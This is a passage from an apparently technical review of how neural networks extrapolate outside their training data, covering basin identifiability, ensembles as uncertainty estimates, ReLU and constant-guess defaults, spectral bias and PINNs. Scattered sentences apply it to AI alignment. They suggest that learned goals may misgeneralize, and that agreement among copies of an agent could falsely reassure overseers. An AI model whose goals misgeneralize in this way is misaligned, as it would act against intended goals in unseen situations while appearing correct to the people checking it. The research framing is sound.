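Each of these resting points is an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into from a whole region of starting states, called its basin. The left valley's basin contains every combination of position and velocity from which the ball ends up in the left valley, including some on the right with enough speed to cross the hump. A trajectory that starts in one basin never enters the other, so recordings from the left basin contain no states from the right basin, however long or numerous they are.

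Göring and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model can fit one basin perfectly and still be wrong in the other. If the unseen basin meets a technical condition, infinitely many laws of motion with a continuous first derivative are exact in the training basin but have at least some fixed amount of error in the unseen one.

The proof builds a version of $h$. Let $f$ be the true law, and choose a small patch in the right basin away from the real resting point. Let $\Lambda$ be a smooth function that equals 1 in the middle of the patch and 0 everywhere outside it, and let $s$ be a law that pulls the ball to a resting point in the middle of the patch. The new law is

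$$g = f + \Lambda\,(s-f).$$

Outside the patch, $g$ equals $f$, so $g$ reproduces every trajectory in the left basin. Inside the patch, $g$ has a false resting point, where the ball stops but no real ball would. Moving this point gives infinitely many such laws.

This proves only that wrong laws fit the data. Training could still have found the right one, but in the experiments it didn't. Göring and colleagues trained three common types of model 50 times each on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but failed to reconstruct the other. For one type, a recurrent network, they also varied the amount of data. Adding data from the same basin didn't change the error across both basins, but when the data came from both, the error fell quickly as the dataset grew. All three types could learn both basins when they had examples of both, so they had enough capacity.

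### When one trajectory is enough

A second theorem in the same paper gives the opposite result for a more restricted kind of model. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) starts from a user-supplied list of candidate terms, called a library, and looks for coefficients that reproduce the data with as few terms as possible.

Suppose the library for the ball's acceleration contains $x$, $y$ and $x^3$, so that the model is $\dot y=\theta_1x+\theta_2y+\theta_3x^3$. If two sets of coefficients, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, both fit a trajectory exactly, subtracting one equation from the other gives

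$$(\theta_1-\theta_1')\,x(t)+(\theta_2-\theta_2')\,y(t)+(\theta_3-\theta_3')\,x(t)^3=0$$

at every moment. Unless the trajectory happens to satisfy an equation of this form, all three differences must be zero. The data then allow only one set of coefficients, and the resulting formula is also correct in the other valley. In general, if the library includes the right terms and at least one training trajectory satisfies no such equation, every model that is exact in the training basin is exact everywhere.

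The exception occurs, for example, when a trajectory runs around a circle of radius 1 and the library contains 1, $x^2$ and $y^2$. Every point on the circle satisfies $x^2+y^2-1=0$, so adding any multiple of $x^2+y^2-1$ to the law doesn't change the fit. One of the test systems has a circular orbit like this, and SINDy could not recover the law from it, though it did from a different trajectory. For some systems, such as an oscillator without friction, every trajectory has this problem.

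SINDy's library of candidate terms also has to include the right ones. Without the $x^3$ term, the law it finds for the Duffing oscillator may be correct only near the training data. Göring and colleagues note that nobody knows the right list of terms for the climate or the brain. Other ways of building physics into a model have the same problem, because the model generalizes correctly only if the built-in assumption is true.

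Together, the two theorems show that whether a problem is identifiable depends on both the data and the functions the model can represent.

A model whose structure is only partly correct can make small errors that grow with distance from the training data. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, analysed models that learn how a law of motion changes with a physical parameter. In the Lorenz system, a simple three-variable model of convection, nine numbers describe how each variable's rate of change responds to small changes in each variable. The Rayleigh number, one of the system's parameters, affects only one of these nine, but an unrestricted network may let all nine depend on it. Trede and colleagues argue that the training data do not determine these false dependences, and that their effect can grow in proportion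 to the parameter outside the training range. This can even create a false tipping point, where the model wrongly predicts an abrupt change in the system's long-term behaviour.

They reduced the problem by penalising unnecessary dependences and by using separate learned features for where the resting points lie and how the system moves around them. Their models could then predict behaviour beyond real tipping points without any data from beyond them.

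### A model that found the other valley

*Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025) showed that a model can sometimes find the second valley without a library of terms. The model was a reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and fixed, so that training fits only a final linear layer. This is one of the types that had failed for Göring and colleagues. After training on ten trajectories from one basin of the same Duffing oscillator, it located the unseen resting point and correctly predicted which valley the ball would end up in for most starting states.

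The result depended on where the training trajectories started. Norton and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities from a square centred on the top of the hump. When the square reached about 7 units or more in each direction, training on one basin worked as well as training on both. When the square reached only 4 units, the network missed the real resting point at 3.16 and predicted a false one near 1.1.

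A likely reason is that a ball with a lot of energy can cross the hump before it settles in the left valley, so a trajectory that belongs to the left basin can contain information about the forces on the right. The starting range may not fully explain the result, because Norton and colleagues also put a small penalty on large weights and started each forecast from ten observations, where Göring and colleagues used one.

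This success doesn't contradict the first theorem, which is only that wrong laws also fit. Norton and colleagues agree that some inductive bias must be responsible, and suggest a preference for solutions with small weights. The result is a reason not to assume that a learned goal will produce the wrong behaviour in an untested situation. The training data may contain relevant information even without an example of that situation.

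### How training can lose a correct solution

Göring and colleagues also asked why training so rarely finds a law that holds in both basins. They took 20 recurrent networks that had already learned both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. Retraining moved the networks away from the correct solution they started with. The error in the basin used for retraining hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about 20-fold.

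To see why, the researchers measured the curvature of the loss around the correct solution along about 500 independent directions in weight space. With data from both basins, the loss curved upward in about 172 directions and was flat in 182. With data from one basin, it curved upward in 103 and was flat in 311. Without the second basin's data, then, the weights could shift slightly in many more directions with almost no effect on the loss. The correct solution wasn't a true minimum in either case, because the loss could still fall in some directions.

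Simplicity bias is another obstacle to training from scratch. With the small initial weights that researchers normally use, every untrained recurrent network in the study had a single resting point, and fitting data from one basin does not require a second. Larger initial weights produced networks with richer behaviour, but these were almost impossible to train.

The shape of the loss around the final weights may matter too. A minimum is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss noticeably, and wide if it doesn't. Researchers often find that networks in wide minima generalize better, although this is disputed, and the usual training method tends to find wide ones. Göring and colleagues compared networks trained on one basin with networks trained on both, measuring sharpness with the loss on a single trajectory that both groups had been trained on. The networks trained on both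 basins were in sharper minima on average, so a preference for wide minima would make training less likely to find such networks. This is a correlation, but it also appeared in a chaotic system with two attractors.

If learned goals behave similarly, retraining an agent on a narrow set of situations could change what it does elsewhere, even if it still acts the same way in those situations.

### Disagreement as a warning

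If several networks fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new input, the training data probably don't determine the answer, and an engineer should run the solver instead.

*Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (Mouli, Maddix and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ensembles of ten FNOs that differed in their random initial weights and in the randomness of training. In one experiment, the input was the rate at which heat spreads through a material, which ranged from 1 to 5 in training and from 7 to 8 in the test. All ten networks fitted the training data with almost no error, but they disagreed on the new inputs. Their disagreement is direct evidence that different functions can tie on the training data, which Shikhman couldn't get from single copies.

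The internal calculations suggest how this happens. The ten networks processed even familiar inputs differently, but the last layer of each turned its intermediate results into the same correct answer. On unfamiliar inputs, the last layers no longer cancelled out the differences.

Mouli and colleagues used the spread of the ten predictions as an error bar. To test these bars, they stretched them all by the same factor until they covered 95% of the actual errors, then compared the average bar length with the average error. A score near 0 means that the bars are long where the errors are large, and a score near 1 means that they are no better than random. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored 0.05, while other common methods scored around 0.8. Because the bars were stretched first, the score doesn't show whether their original lengths were right.

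Ten networks take about ten times as much computation as one, which reduces a surrogate's speed advantage. Mouli and colleagues therefore also built DiverseNO, a single network with several output layers that are trained to differ from one another while each still fits the data. For the same amount of computation, its predictions had a mean squared error 49% to 80% lower than the ensemble's, and its error bars were about as informative.

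Error bars can show where a prediction is likely to be wrong, but they don't correct it. The researchers used them to decide where to correct the outputs to satisfy a conservation law. This helped with small and medium shifts, but errors on the two harder equations remained high under large shifts.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Comparing networks trained on the same data can warn of extrapolation errors only if the networks extrapolate differently. For example, when the rod surrogate that multiplies each sine shape by one learned number is trained on the first five shapes, the multiplier for the sixth keeps its initial value. If ten copies start with random multipliers, their predictions agree on familiar profiles and differ on one with six humps, which correctly signals that the six-hump predictions are unreliable. But if every multiplier starts at zero, all ten copies predict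 that a six-hump profile vanishes at once. That prediction is almost completely wrong shortly after the start, when the real profile has hardly faded.

The size of the disagreement is also partly arbitrary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) works this out for a linear model. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$s^2\,\|Px\|^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that points in directions absent from the training data and $s$ is the scale of the random initial weights. Doubling $s$ makes the variance four times as large, although nobody has learned anything more or less about the problem. A proper Bayesian calculation would replace $s$ with a measure of how uncertain the weights were before training. In this model disagreement correctly picks out the unfamiliar directions, but its size says little about the likely error.

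Larger networks can share a bias even when no one deliberately chooses their initial weights. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined graph neural networks, which pass information between linked points. Separately trained copies converged to very similar functions and kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. *Position* (2025) shows the same problem on artificial data with almost no noise. The ensemble's estimate of uncertainty due to limited knowledge stayed low despite a systematic error, and its noise estimate wrongly included part of that error. The FourCastNet copies trained without strong cyclones may be a real-world example of shared bias, since the cyclones in their forecasts tended to stop intensifying near the same pressure.

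Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that no ensemble can guarantee a warning, because it never compares the new input with the training inputs. They also tested a method that makes this comparison using features the network has learned. When they trained it on cars with one rear shape and applied it to cars with others, its uncertainty was concentrated around the changed rear. This method can also fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

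Tangsali and colleagues compared ensembles with two other methods of estimating uncertainty. On the car data, all three generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger, but their ranking changed with the dataset and the measure. The researchers recommend testing any such estimate on deliberately shifted cases before relying on it as a warning. Agents have no solver to check against, so if several copies of an agent choose the same action in a new situation because of a shared bias, people could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that the copies are pursuing the intended goal.

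## What does a network do by default where it has no data?

Separately trained copies of a network can make the same error outside their training data because they share an architecture and a training method, which strongly influence how each copy extrapolates. Their predictions there often follow a regular pattern even when they are wrong. Small networks with few inputs tend to extrapolate in a straight line, while large image and text networks often drift towards a single answer regardless of the input.

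### Straight lines beyond the data

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of its units takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function called an activation. A common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which returns zero for negative $z$ and $z$ itself otherwise. In an MLP with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit can add one corner to the graph of the output. The graph is therefore made of straight segments, and it continues in a straight line beyond the outermost corners.

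Suppose such a network learns $x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1. The slope of $x^2$ at the right-hand edge is 2, so the last segment has a slope of about 2. If there are no corners further out, the network continues as

$$\hat f(x)\approx 1+2(x-1)=2x-1 .$$

At $x=3$ this gives 5 instead of 9, and at $x=10$ it gives 19 instead of 100. The slope is usually a little below 2, because the last segment follows the average slope of the curve over its length. With the last corner at 0.8, the slope is 1.8 and the prediction at $x=3$ is 4.6. More examples between −1 and 1 can improve the fit there, but the error at $x=3$ stays at about 4.

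The architecture alone guarantees a straight line only eventually, since a network could have another corner at $x=2$ or $x=50$. Xu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training produces a network that straightens out quickly. Let the input move away from the origin in a direction $v$, so that $x_0=tv$. For any step $h>0$, the slope

$$\frac{\hat f(x_0+hv)-\hat f(x_0)}{h}$$

approaches a constant $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from $\beta_v$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

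The proof assumes one hidden layer with infinitely many units, random initial weights of a particular scale, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In this setting, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, training is equivalent to fitting a weighted sum of fixed functions. Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly, so the experiments matter more. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary MLPs with various depths, widths and learning rates, and fitted straight lines to their predictions along thousands of random directions. Just outside the training range, the lines already accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

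The theorem doesn't cover every kind of gap in the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) finds that predictions for a new point near the origin follow a quadratic curve instead.

Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 using networks with three different activations. The ReLU network continued roughly as $6x-9$. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 at one end and 23 at the other, because sigmoid units level off in both directions.

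The third activation was GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The network's output grew on both sides. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, but fitting a parabola takes units that face both ways. At $x=200$ the network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Fourteen of the 15 GELU networks behaved like this, and the exception was a poor fit whose units all faced the same way.

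### When a straight line is the right answer

If the true function is linear, a network that continues in straight lines can be right at any distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition for this in the same idealised setting. If the support of the training data contains a connected region with points in every direction from the origin, the network's predictions converge to the true linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows.

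A tiny network shows why every direction matters. Let its output be

$$\hat f(x)=a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x),$$

and let the true function be $3x$. If every training example has a positive $x$, training sets $a$ to 3. The second unit returns zero on all these examples, so $b$ keeps its initial value. If that value is zero, the network predicts 0 at $x=-10$, where the truth is −30. Ordinary linear regression through the origin would need only one example, because it uses the same coefficient on both sides.

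The experiments agreed with the theorem. MLPs extrapolated linear functions well when trained on data that covered all directions, but their errors were much larger if some inputs were always negative or one input never changed in the training data.

If the rod surrogate takes the sizes of the sine shapes as inputs, its training profiles cover every direction among the first five shapes. The theorem then applies to hotter mixtures of those five, but not to a profile with ten humps.

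Xu and colleagues point out that misleading correlations create the same kind of gap. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, the data have no examples in the direction "camel without desert". The CoinRun agent's training had a similar gap, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

The true function may also have corners. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network can learn $|x|$ and extrapolate it almost perfectly if the training range includes the corner at zero. Such a network could in principle also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three teeth would give it no information about the other 47.

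### Building in the nonlinear step

Most functions in physics are neither linear nor made of a few straight pieces. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the network the nonlinear part, so that its MLPs only have to learn a nearly linear function. They tested this on graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for each node of a graph and update it by applying an MLP to each neighbour's numbers and combining the results, usually by adding them.

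One task was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes. A classical algorithm updates the shortest distance to node $u$ by

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\bigl[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\bigr],$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$ and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge between them. If the network combines its neighbours' results by taking the minimum, the MLP only has to learn an addition. If it adds them, the MLP has to imitate the minimum, which it can do within the training range but not far outside it. Networks with the minimum built in extrapolated well to new graph structures and edge lengths, and those that added did not.

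Xu and colleagues proved that a simple graph network with a built-in maximum learns the right rule for finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has, provided the training graphs vary enough. Training only on rings, where every node has exactly two neighbours, does not meet this condition.

The nonlinear step can also go into the inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the inverse-square term for each pair of bodies. This term added no information, because it can be calculated from the masses and positions the network already had, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances.

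*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives a simpler example. A network with tanh units, which level off in both directions, learned $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and levelled off outside that range. The same architecture with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as its inputs had an error below 1% outside the range. Training loss could not distinguish the two networks. It also could not show that the periodic inputs were the right ones, because a polynomial can match the sine wave closely on this interval. If the data had come from that polynomial, the periodic inputs would have made the network extrapolate incorrectly.

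### Falling back on the best constant guess

Straight-line growth is not what researchers usually see when they give an image classifier strange pictures. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that networks with high-dimensional inputs revert to the best constant guess as the inputs become less familiar. This is the one answer that would have given the lowest training loss if the network had to return it for every input:

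$$c^*=\arg\min_c \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(c,y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct training answers and $\ell$ is the loss. For squared error, $c^*$ is the average of the answers. For a classifier, $c^*$ is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes the network would drift towards predicting a 10% probability for each.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks for images, a transformer for text, and three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches, skin lesions photographed in other countries, and product reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the best constant guess. Some of the networks also predicted their own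 margin of error, which grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking to zero.

A layer computes $\sigma(W\phi+b)$, where $\phi$ is the list of numbers it receives, $W$ its weights and $b$ its constants. In the proposed mechanism, training concentrates the weights on the few directions that $\phi$ takes for training inputs. For an unfamiliar input, $\phi$ lies partly outside these directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller. The signal weakens further in later layers, until the constants largely determine the output. To test the effect of the constants alone, Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero. The output came close to the best single guess for all inputs.

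Their theory explains the weakening signal better than it explains the constant output that remains. They prove that in simplified deep ReLU networks, only a narrow set of directions can carry a strong signal to the output. But the remaining constant depends on the training examples closest to the decision boundary, and it matches the best guess only if those examples' labels are typical of the whole dataset.

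Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they made small changes to images of digits, chosen to increase a classifier's error as much as possible, the internal signal grew stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A model that estimated people's ages from their faces reverted to the constant guess when the images were blurred, but gave higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can evidently contain an exaggerated version of a cue that the network relies on.

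### Why the two defaults do not conflict

The straight-line theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction. Most of the inputs Kang and colleagues used were unfamiliar in other ways, such as being blurred or drawn in a new style, and their proof covers only inputs of limited size.

Even a linear model can show both patterns. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, but only the first one varied in training, around an average of zero, and that it learned

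$$\hat f(x)=\bar y+3x_1,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average training answer. If $x_1$ keeps growing, so does the prediction. Now take an input of length 1 that points in a random direction. Its first component is typically about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so the prediction is within a few hundredths of $\bar y$. With so many inputs, a random change lies almost entirely in directions that the model ignores.

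Rocha and colleagues therefore expect outputs to grow without limit mainly in networks with few inputs, no cap on their output and no normalisation. A classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit because they must add up to 1. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, so a much larger input hardly changes what the later layers receive.

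Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation step keeps the average output of infinitely wide networks bounded for any training data. Without it, some training sets make that output grow without limit. They also trained real networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Predictions from networks with layer normalisation accounted for about 50% of the variation in the target property, compared with 31% for a network without it.

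A bounded answer can still be wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues tested normalised networks on a linear function, the outputs levelled off when they should have continued in a straight line. Networks can also revert to the constant guess without normalisation, since Kang and colleagues saw the same weakening signal in networks that didn't use it.

### How far more data can help

Rocha and colleagues argue that a network generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes the true mechanism exactly. That may be true arbitrarily far from the training data, but an approximation can still be useful for some distance beyond it. Adcock and colleagues show when more training examples improve the approximation in that region.

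Some methods assume that the true function is holomorphic, which roughly means that power series describe it exactly, even for complex inputs. Two such functions that agree throughout an interval agree wherever both are holomorphic. The assumption therefore rules out a hidden difference $h$ that is zero on the training data but not elsewhere. Since $x^2$ is holomorphic, the examples between −1 and 1 determine its value at 3 for a method that uses this assumption. The ReLU network's error comes from its bias towards straight lines.

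Small errors can still grow quickly. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays within one millionth of zero between −1 and 1 can reach about 22 at $x=3$. Adcock and colleagues' theorem keeps this growth under control by requiring more smoothness for longer distances. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in every variable, and the test inputs may lie anywhere in a larger box. With $m$ examples free of noise, the error falls roughly as

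$$m^{\,1-1/p},$$

where $p$ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for smoother functions. If $p=\tfrac12$, doubling the data halves the error. The box can be much longer in variables on which the function depends very smoothly.

With a single variable, keeping extrapolation stable slows learning from an exponential rate to a power of $m$. With infinitely many variables, learning inside the training range already follows a power of $m$, and the same power can hold in a moderately larger box. Adcock and colleagues call this consequence a "blessing of high dimensionality". High-dimensional problems are still hard, but extrapolation adds less to the difficulty than it does with a single variable.

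The guarantee covers specially constructed networks that imitate polynomials, and their designer must know in advance how large the box is. Ordinary networks did well in the experiments without meeting either condition, and no theorem yet explains why. They learned more slowly outside the training range, however. On a six-input model of an electrical circuit, the error fell with the amount of training data $m$ as $m^{-0.40}$ inside the range and as $m^{-0.19}$ when the test range was 30% wider. At those rates, halving the error takes about six times as much data inside the range and nearly 40 times as much in the wider one. With more data, FNOs also improved on fluid-flow problems whose inputs were rougher than those in training.

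### Predicting the form of an error

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) shows how much an engineer can predict from the activation function alone. Soil under a new building sinks quickly at first and then more slowly, in this example by $100(1-e^{-t/2})$ millimetres after $t$ years. Kumar trained three networks that differed only in their activation function on 20 measurements from the first two years, and all three fitted the data to within about 3 mm.

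By year ten the soil has sunk by 99.3 mm. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, because it continued in a straight line. The tanh and sigmoid networks predicted about 60 mm, as if the sinking had stopped after year two. Anyone who knew the activations could have said in advance which networks would overestimate the sinking and which would underestimate it. The size of the error was harder to predict. Extending the true curve at its year-two slope of 18.4 mm per year would give 210 mm, not 290.

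The training loss can also help predict the default. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a system earned 1 point for naming the right class of an image, lost 4 for naming a wrong one, and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one earns −3.5 points on average. On unfamiliar images, a network trained to predict the points for each action drifted towards predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained increasingly often. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining had never been a correct answer in training, kept naming classes. The two earned similar scores on familiar images.

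If learned goals generalize the same way, a network trained to score behaviour may keep raising its scores as the behaviour becomes more extreme, and a fine-tuned language model may fall back to earlier behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Such a fallback may not be reliable, since speckled noise pushed the age model's estimates further from the default.

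## Does the preference for slowly varying functions explain the failures?

Gradient descent fits the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, a tendency called spectral bias. This helps explain why some networks are slow to train, but it explains much less about why surrogates extrapolate badly to later times, new frequencies, or both, although some researchers have suspected it as a cause.

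### Why training fits broad shapes first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles each. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the network's fit to the fast waves more than its fit to the slow ones.

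The bias can be useful. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues added a rapidly varying error to the correct answers for images of handwritten digits. Early in training, the network learned the correct answers but not the error. Its predictions got worse later, as it began to fit the error too.

The NTK approximation for very wide networks shows how the bias arises. Let $e$ be the list of the network's errors at the training points, and let $\tau$ be the training time, as opposed to the physical time $t$. A change in the weights that corrects the output at one point also changes the outputs at other points. The kernel $K$ is a table that records the strength of this effect for every pair of points. With a squared loss and very small steps, the errors obey

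$$\frac{de}{d\tau}=-K e .$$

In a very wide network, $K$ hardly changes during training. The errors then split into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of $K$, which shrink at different rates. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as

$$c(\tau)=c(0)\,e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

At $\tau=5$, a pattern with $\lambda=1$ has 0.7% of its error left, while a pattern with $\lambda=0.01$ still has 95%. The second pattern needs 100 times as much training to get down to 0.7%.

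The eigenvalues generally fall as the frequency rises, because a correction at one point pushes nearby outputs in the same direction. These pushes add up when the error is one broad hump, because neighbouring points need similar corrections, and largely cancel when it is a fine ripple, because neighbouring points need opposite ones. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits into such patterns, and showed that networks learn the simpler patterns more easily when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere.

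### What remains after training

These rates describe errors at the training points. To predict the output at a new point $x$, Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and why PINNs fail to train*, use a formula that for ordinary training data becomes

$$\hat u(x)\approx k(x)\,K^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-K\tau}\bigr)\,y .$$

Here $y$ is the list of correct training values, $k(x)$ holds the kernel's values between $x$ and each training point, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With enough training, the exponential term vanishes, and so does the effect of differences in learning speed. The prediction then depends only on how the kernel relates the new point to the training points.

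A preference for smooth functions can survive even then. Among all functions that fit the data, the fully trained network is the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the size of pattern $i$ in the function. A pattern with $\lambda=0.01$ therefore costs 100 times as much as an equally large one with $\lambda=1$. So spectral bias could make a network extrapolate too smoothly. If that were the main cause of the failures, the predictions should be missing mostly high frequencies.

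Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to PINNs. They found that most of the eigenvalues were close to zero, so a PINN would learn some patterns extremely slowly. The equation-residual loss also usually had much larger eigenvalues than the boundary-condition loss. A PINN for the rod could therefore learn to satisfy the heat equation long before it had the right temperatures at the ends, and until then it would be solving the wrong problem. Reweighting the two losses so that they fell at similar rates improved training.

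PINNs don't always learn low frequencies first. Wang and colleagues note that the eigenvalues looked similar for solutions of different frequencies, which may explain an earlier observation that PINNs learn all frequencies at almost the same time. Another possible reason is that taking the second derivative of $\sin(n\pi x)$ multiplies its amplitude by $n^2\pi^2$, so errors at high frequencies count for more in the equation-residual loss.

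### Extrapolating in time

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) tested the suspicion about high frequencies directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They trained PINNs on four equations for times up to $t=0.5$ and evaluated them up to $t=1$. Two were versions of the heat equation with an added heat source. The solution of the first, a diffusion equation, is a single fading sine wave, and the solution of the second, a diffusion–reaction equation, is a fading mixture of five sine waves. The other two were Burgers' equation with viscosity and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate.

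All four networks had almost no error in the training period. Beyond it, the predictions for the two diffusion problems were good, and the one for diffusion–reaction was still close to the true solution at $t=1$. The predictions for the Burgers' and Allen–Cahn equations were poor. On Burgers' equation, the relative L2 error rose from 0.003 in the training period to 0.53 afterwards. In all four cases the error grew exponentially after $t=0.5$, so even the good predictions would probably fail eventually.

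Once a network fitted the training period, using more layers, wider layers, more training points or longer training made no difference to the extrapolation. The loss penalises violations of the equation only at points before $t=0.5$, which helps to explain this result.

Fesser and colleagues then split the true and predicted solutions into waves of different frequencies. Most of the error was in the low frequencies, where spectral bias should do the least harm. This is partly because the low-frequency waves were larger to begin with, but the networks still got the broad shape of the solution wrong. They also tested networks designed to learn high frequencies more easily. On Burgers' equation, the extrapolation errors of these networks were between 0.54 and 0.80, slightly to considerably worse than the ordinary network's.

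The four equations differed in how the mixture of frequencies changed over time. In the two diffusion problems, all the waves faded by the same factor $e^{-t}$, so their proportions stayed the same. In the other two, the proportions changed. Fesser and colleagues call this a shift in the support of the spectrum, meaning the frequencies present in the solution, not the support of the training distribution. They measured it by the distance

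$$W=\sum_k |F_1(k)-F_2(k)|,$$

where $F_1(k)$ and $F_2(k)$ are the shares of the total wave amplitude at frequencies up to $k$ at two different times. If every wave shrinks by half, the shares don't change and $W=0$. If every wave moves up by one frequency step, $W=1$. The distance stayed at zero for the two diffusion problems. For Burgers' and Allen–Cahn it jumped between periods, and the networks didn't reproduce these jumps.

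Four equations are too few to establish a rule, so Fesser and colleagues also constructed problems with the solution

$$u(x,t)=e^{-t}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\sin(jx)}{j},$$

where $K$ is now the number of waves. PINNs extrapolated well even when $K$ was large, although they needed to be bigger. In another test with 20 waves, the highest frequencies were similar to those in the Allen–Cahn problem, yet the extrapolation was nearly perfect. High frequencies alone therefore can't explain the failures.

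But these problems are also unusually easy to continue in time, because the shape of the solution never changes and the network only has to extend the curve $e^{-t}$. When Fesser and colleagues made the waves fade faster, as $e^{-Mt}$, the extrapolation error rose, although the proportions of the frequencies still didn't change. A straight-line continuation from $t=0.5$ shows why this could happen. At $t=1$, it gives 0.30 instead of 0.37 for $M=1$, but −0.11 instead of 0.05 for $M=3$. A changing mixture of frequencies may therefore be one of several things that make a solution hard to continue.

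### What reduced the error over time

Fesser and colleagues got their largest improvement from transfer learning. They trained a PINN on Burgers' equation with three different viscosities, then retrained only the last layer for a fourth. In the runs they checked against a numerical solution, this cut the extrapolation error by 82% on average compared with training from scratch.

However, the first stage of training covered the whole period up to $t=1$, so the network had already learned how similar flows develop at later times, much like the weather models that had seen strong storms in other places. When the first stage also stopped at $t=0.5$, the error fell by 51%. This is better evidence that extrapolation improved, though it comes from one equation. Both versions fitted the training period less well than a network trained from scratch.

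Fesser and colleagues found that the activation function made little difference to extrapolation. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) disagree in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*. They replaced tanh in the last layer with a learned combination of functions, which reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.16 on Allen–Cahn and from 0.15 to 0.10 on the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves. These figures are for the best of several combinations, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

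The newer study trained up to $t=0.5$ and tested between 0.8 and 1. It used the true solution between 0.5 and 0.8 to decide when to stop training, which Fesser and colleagues did not do. It then retrained the last layer at 80 points from that middle period where the network violated the equation most. Together, the new activation functions and the retraining reduced the error by an average of 40% across three equations. The retraining needed no solution data, but it extended the period in which training enforced the equation.

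Surrogates that predict by rollout apply the same one-step rule at every time, but they can also fail at times later than those in training. In *Stable Long-Horizon PDE Forecasting via Latent Structured Spectral Propagators* (2026), an FNO and two other neural operators trained on 50-step predictions of shallow water had severe error growth between steps 51 and 90.

### Later times and new frequencies

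A new frequency in the input is a different problem from a later time. For the heated rod, or for a string with fixed ends that starts at rest, the solution has the form

$$u(x,t)=\sum_n a_n\,g_n(t)\sin(n\pi x),$$

where $a_n$ is the size of the $n$th sine shape at the start and $g_n(t)$ is the factor by which it has changed at time $t$. Extrapolating in time means predicting $g_n(t)$ at a later $t$ for a familiar shape. An input with a new frequency requires $g_n(t)$ for an unfamiliar shape, even if the time is familiar.

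The two problems can occur together when the equation is nonlinear. Burgers' equation contains the product of $u$ and its slope. If $u=\sin(\pi x)$, that product is $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sin(2\pi x)$, which has twice the frequency. This process continues to produce higher frequencies until viscosity damps them. A PINN for Burgers' equation may therefore have to predict new frequencies as well as later times, while one for the diffusion problems only has to predict later times.

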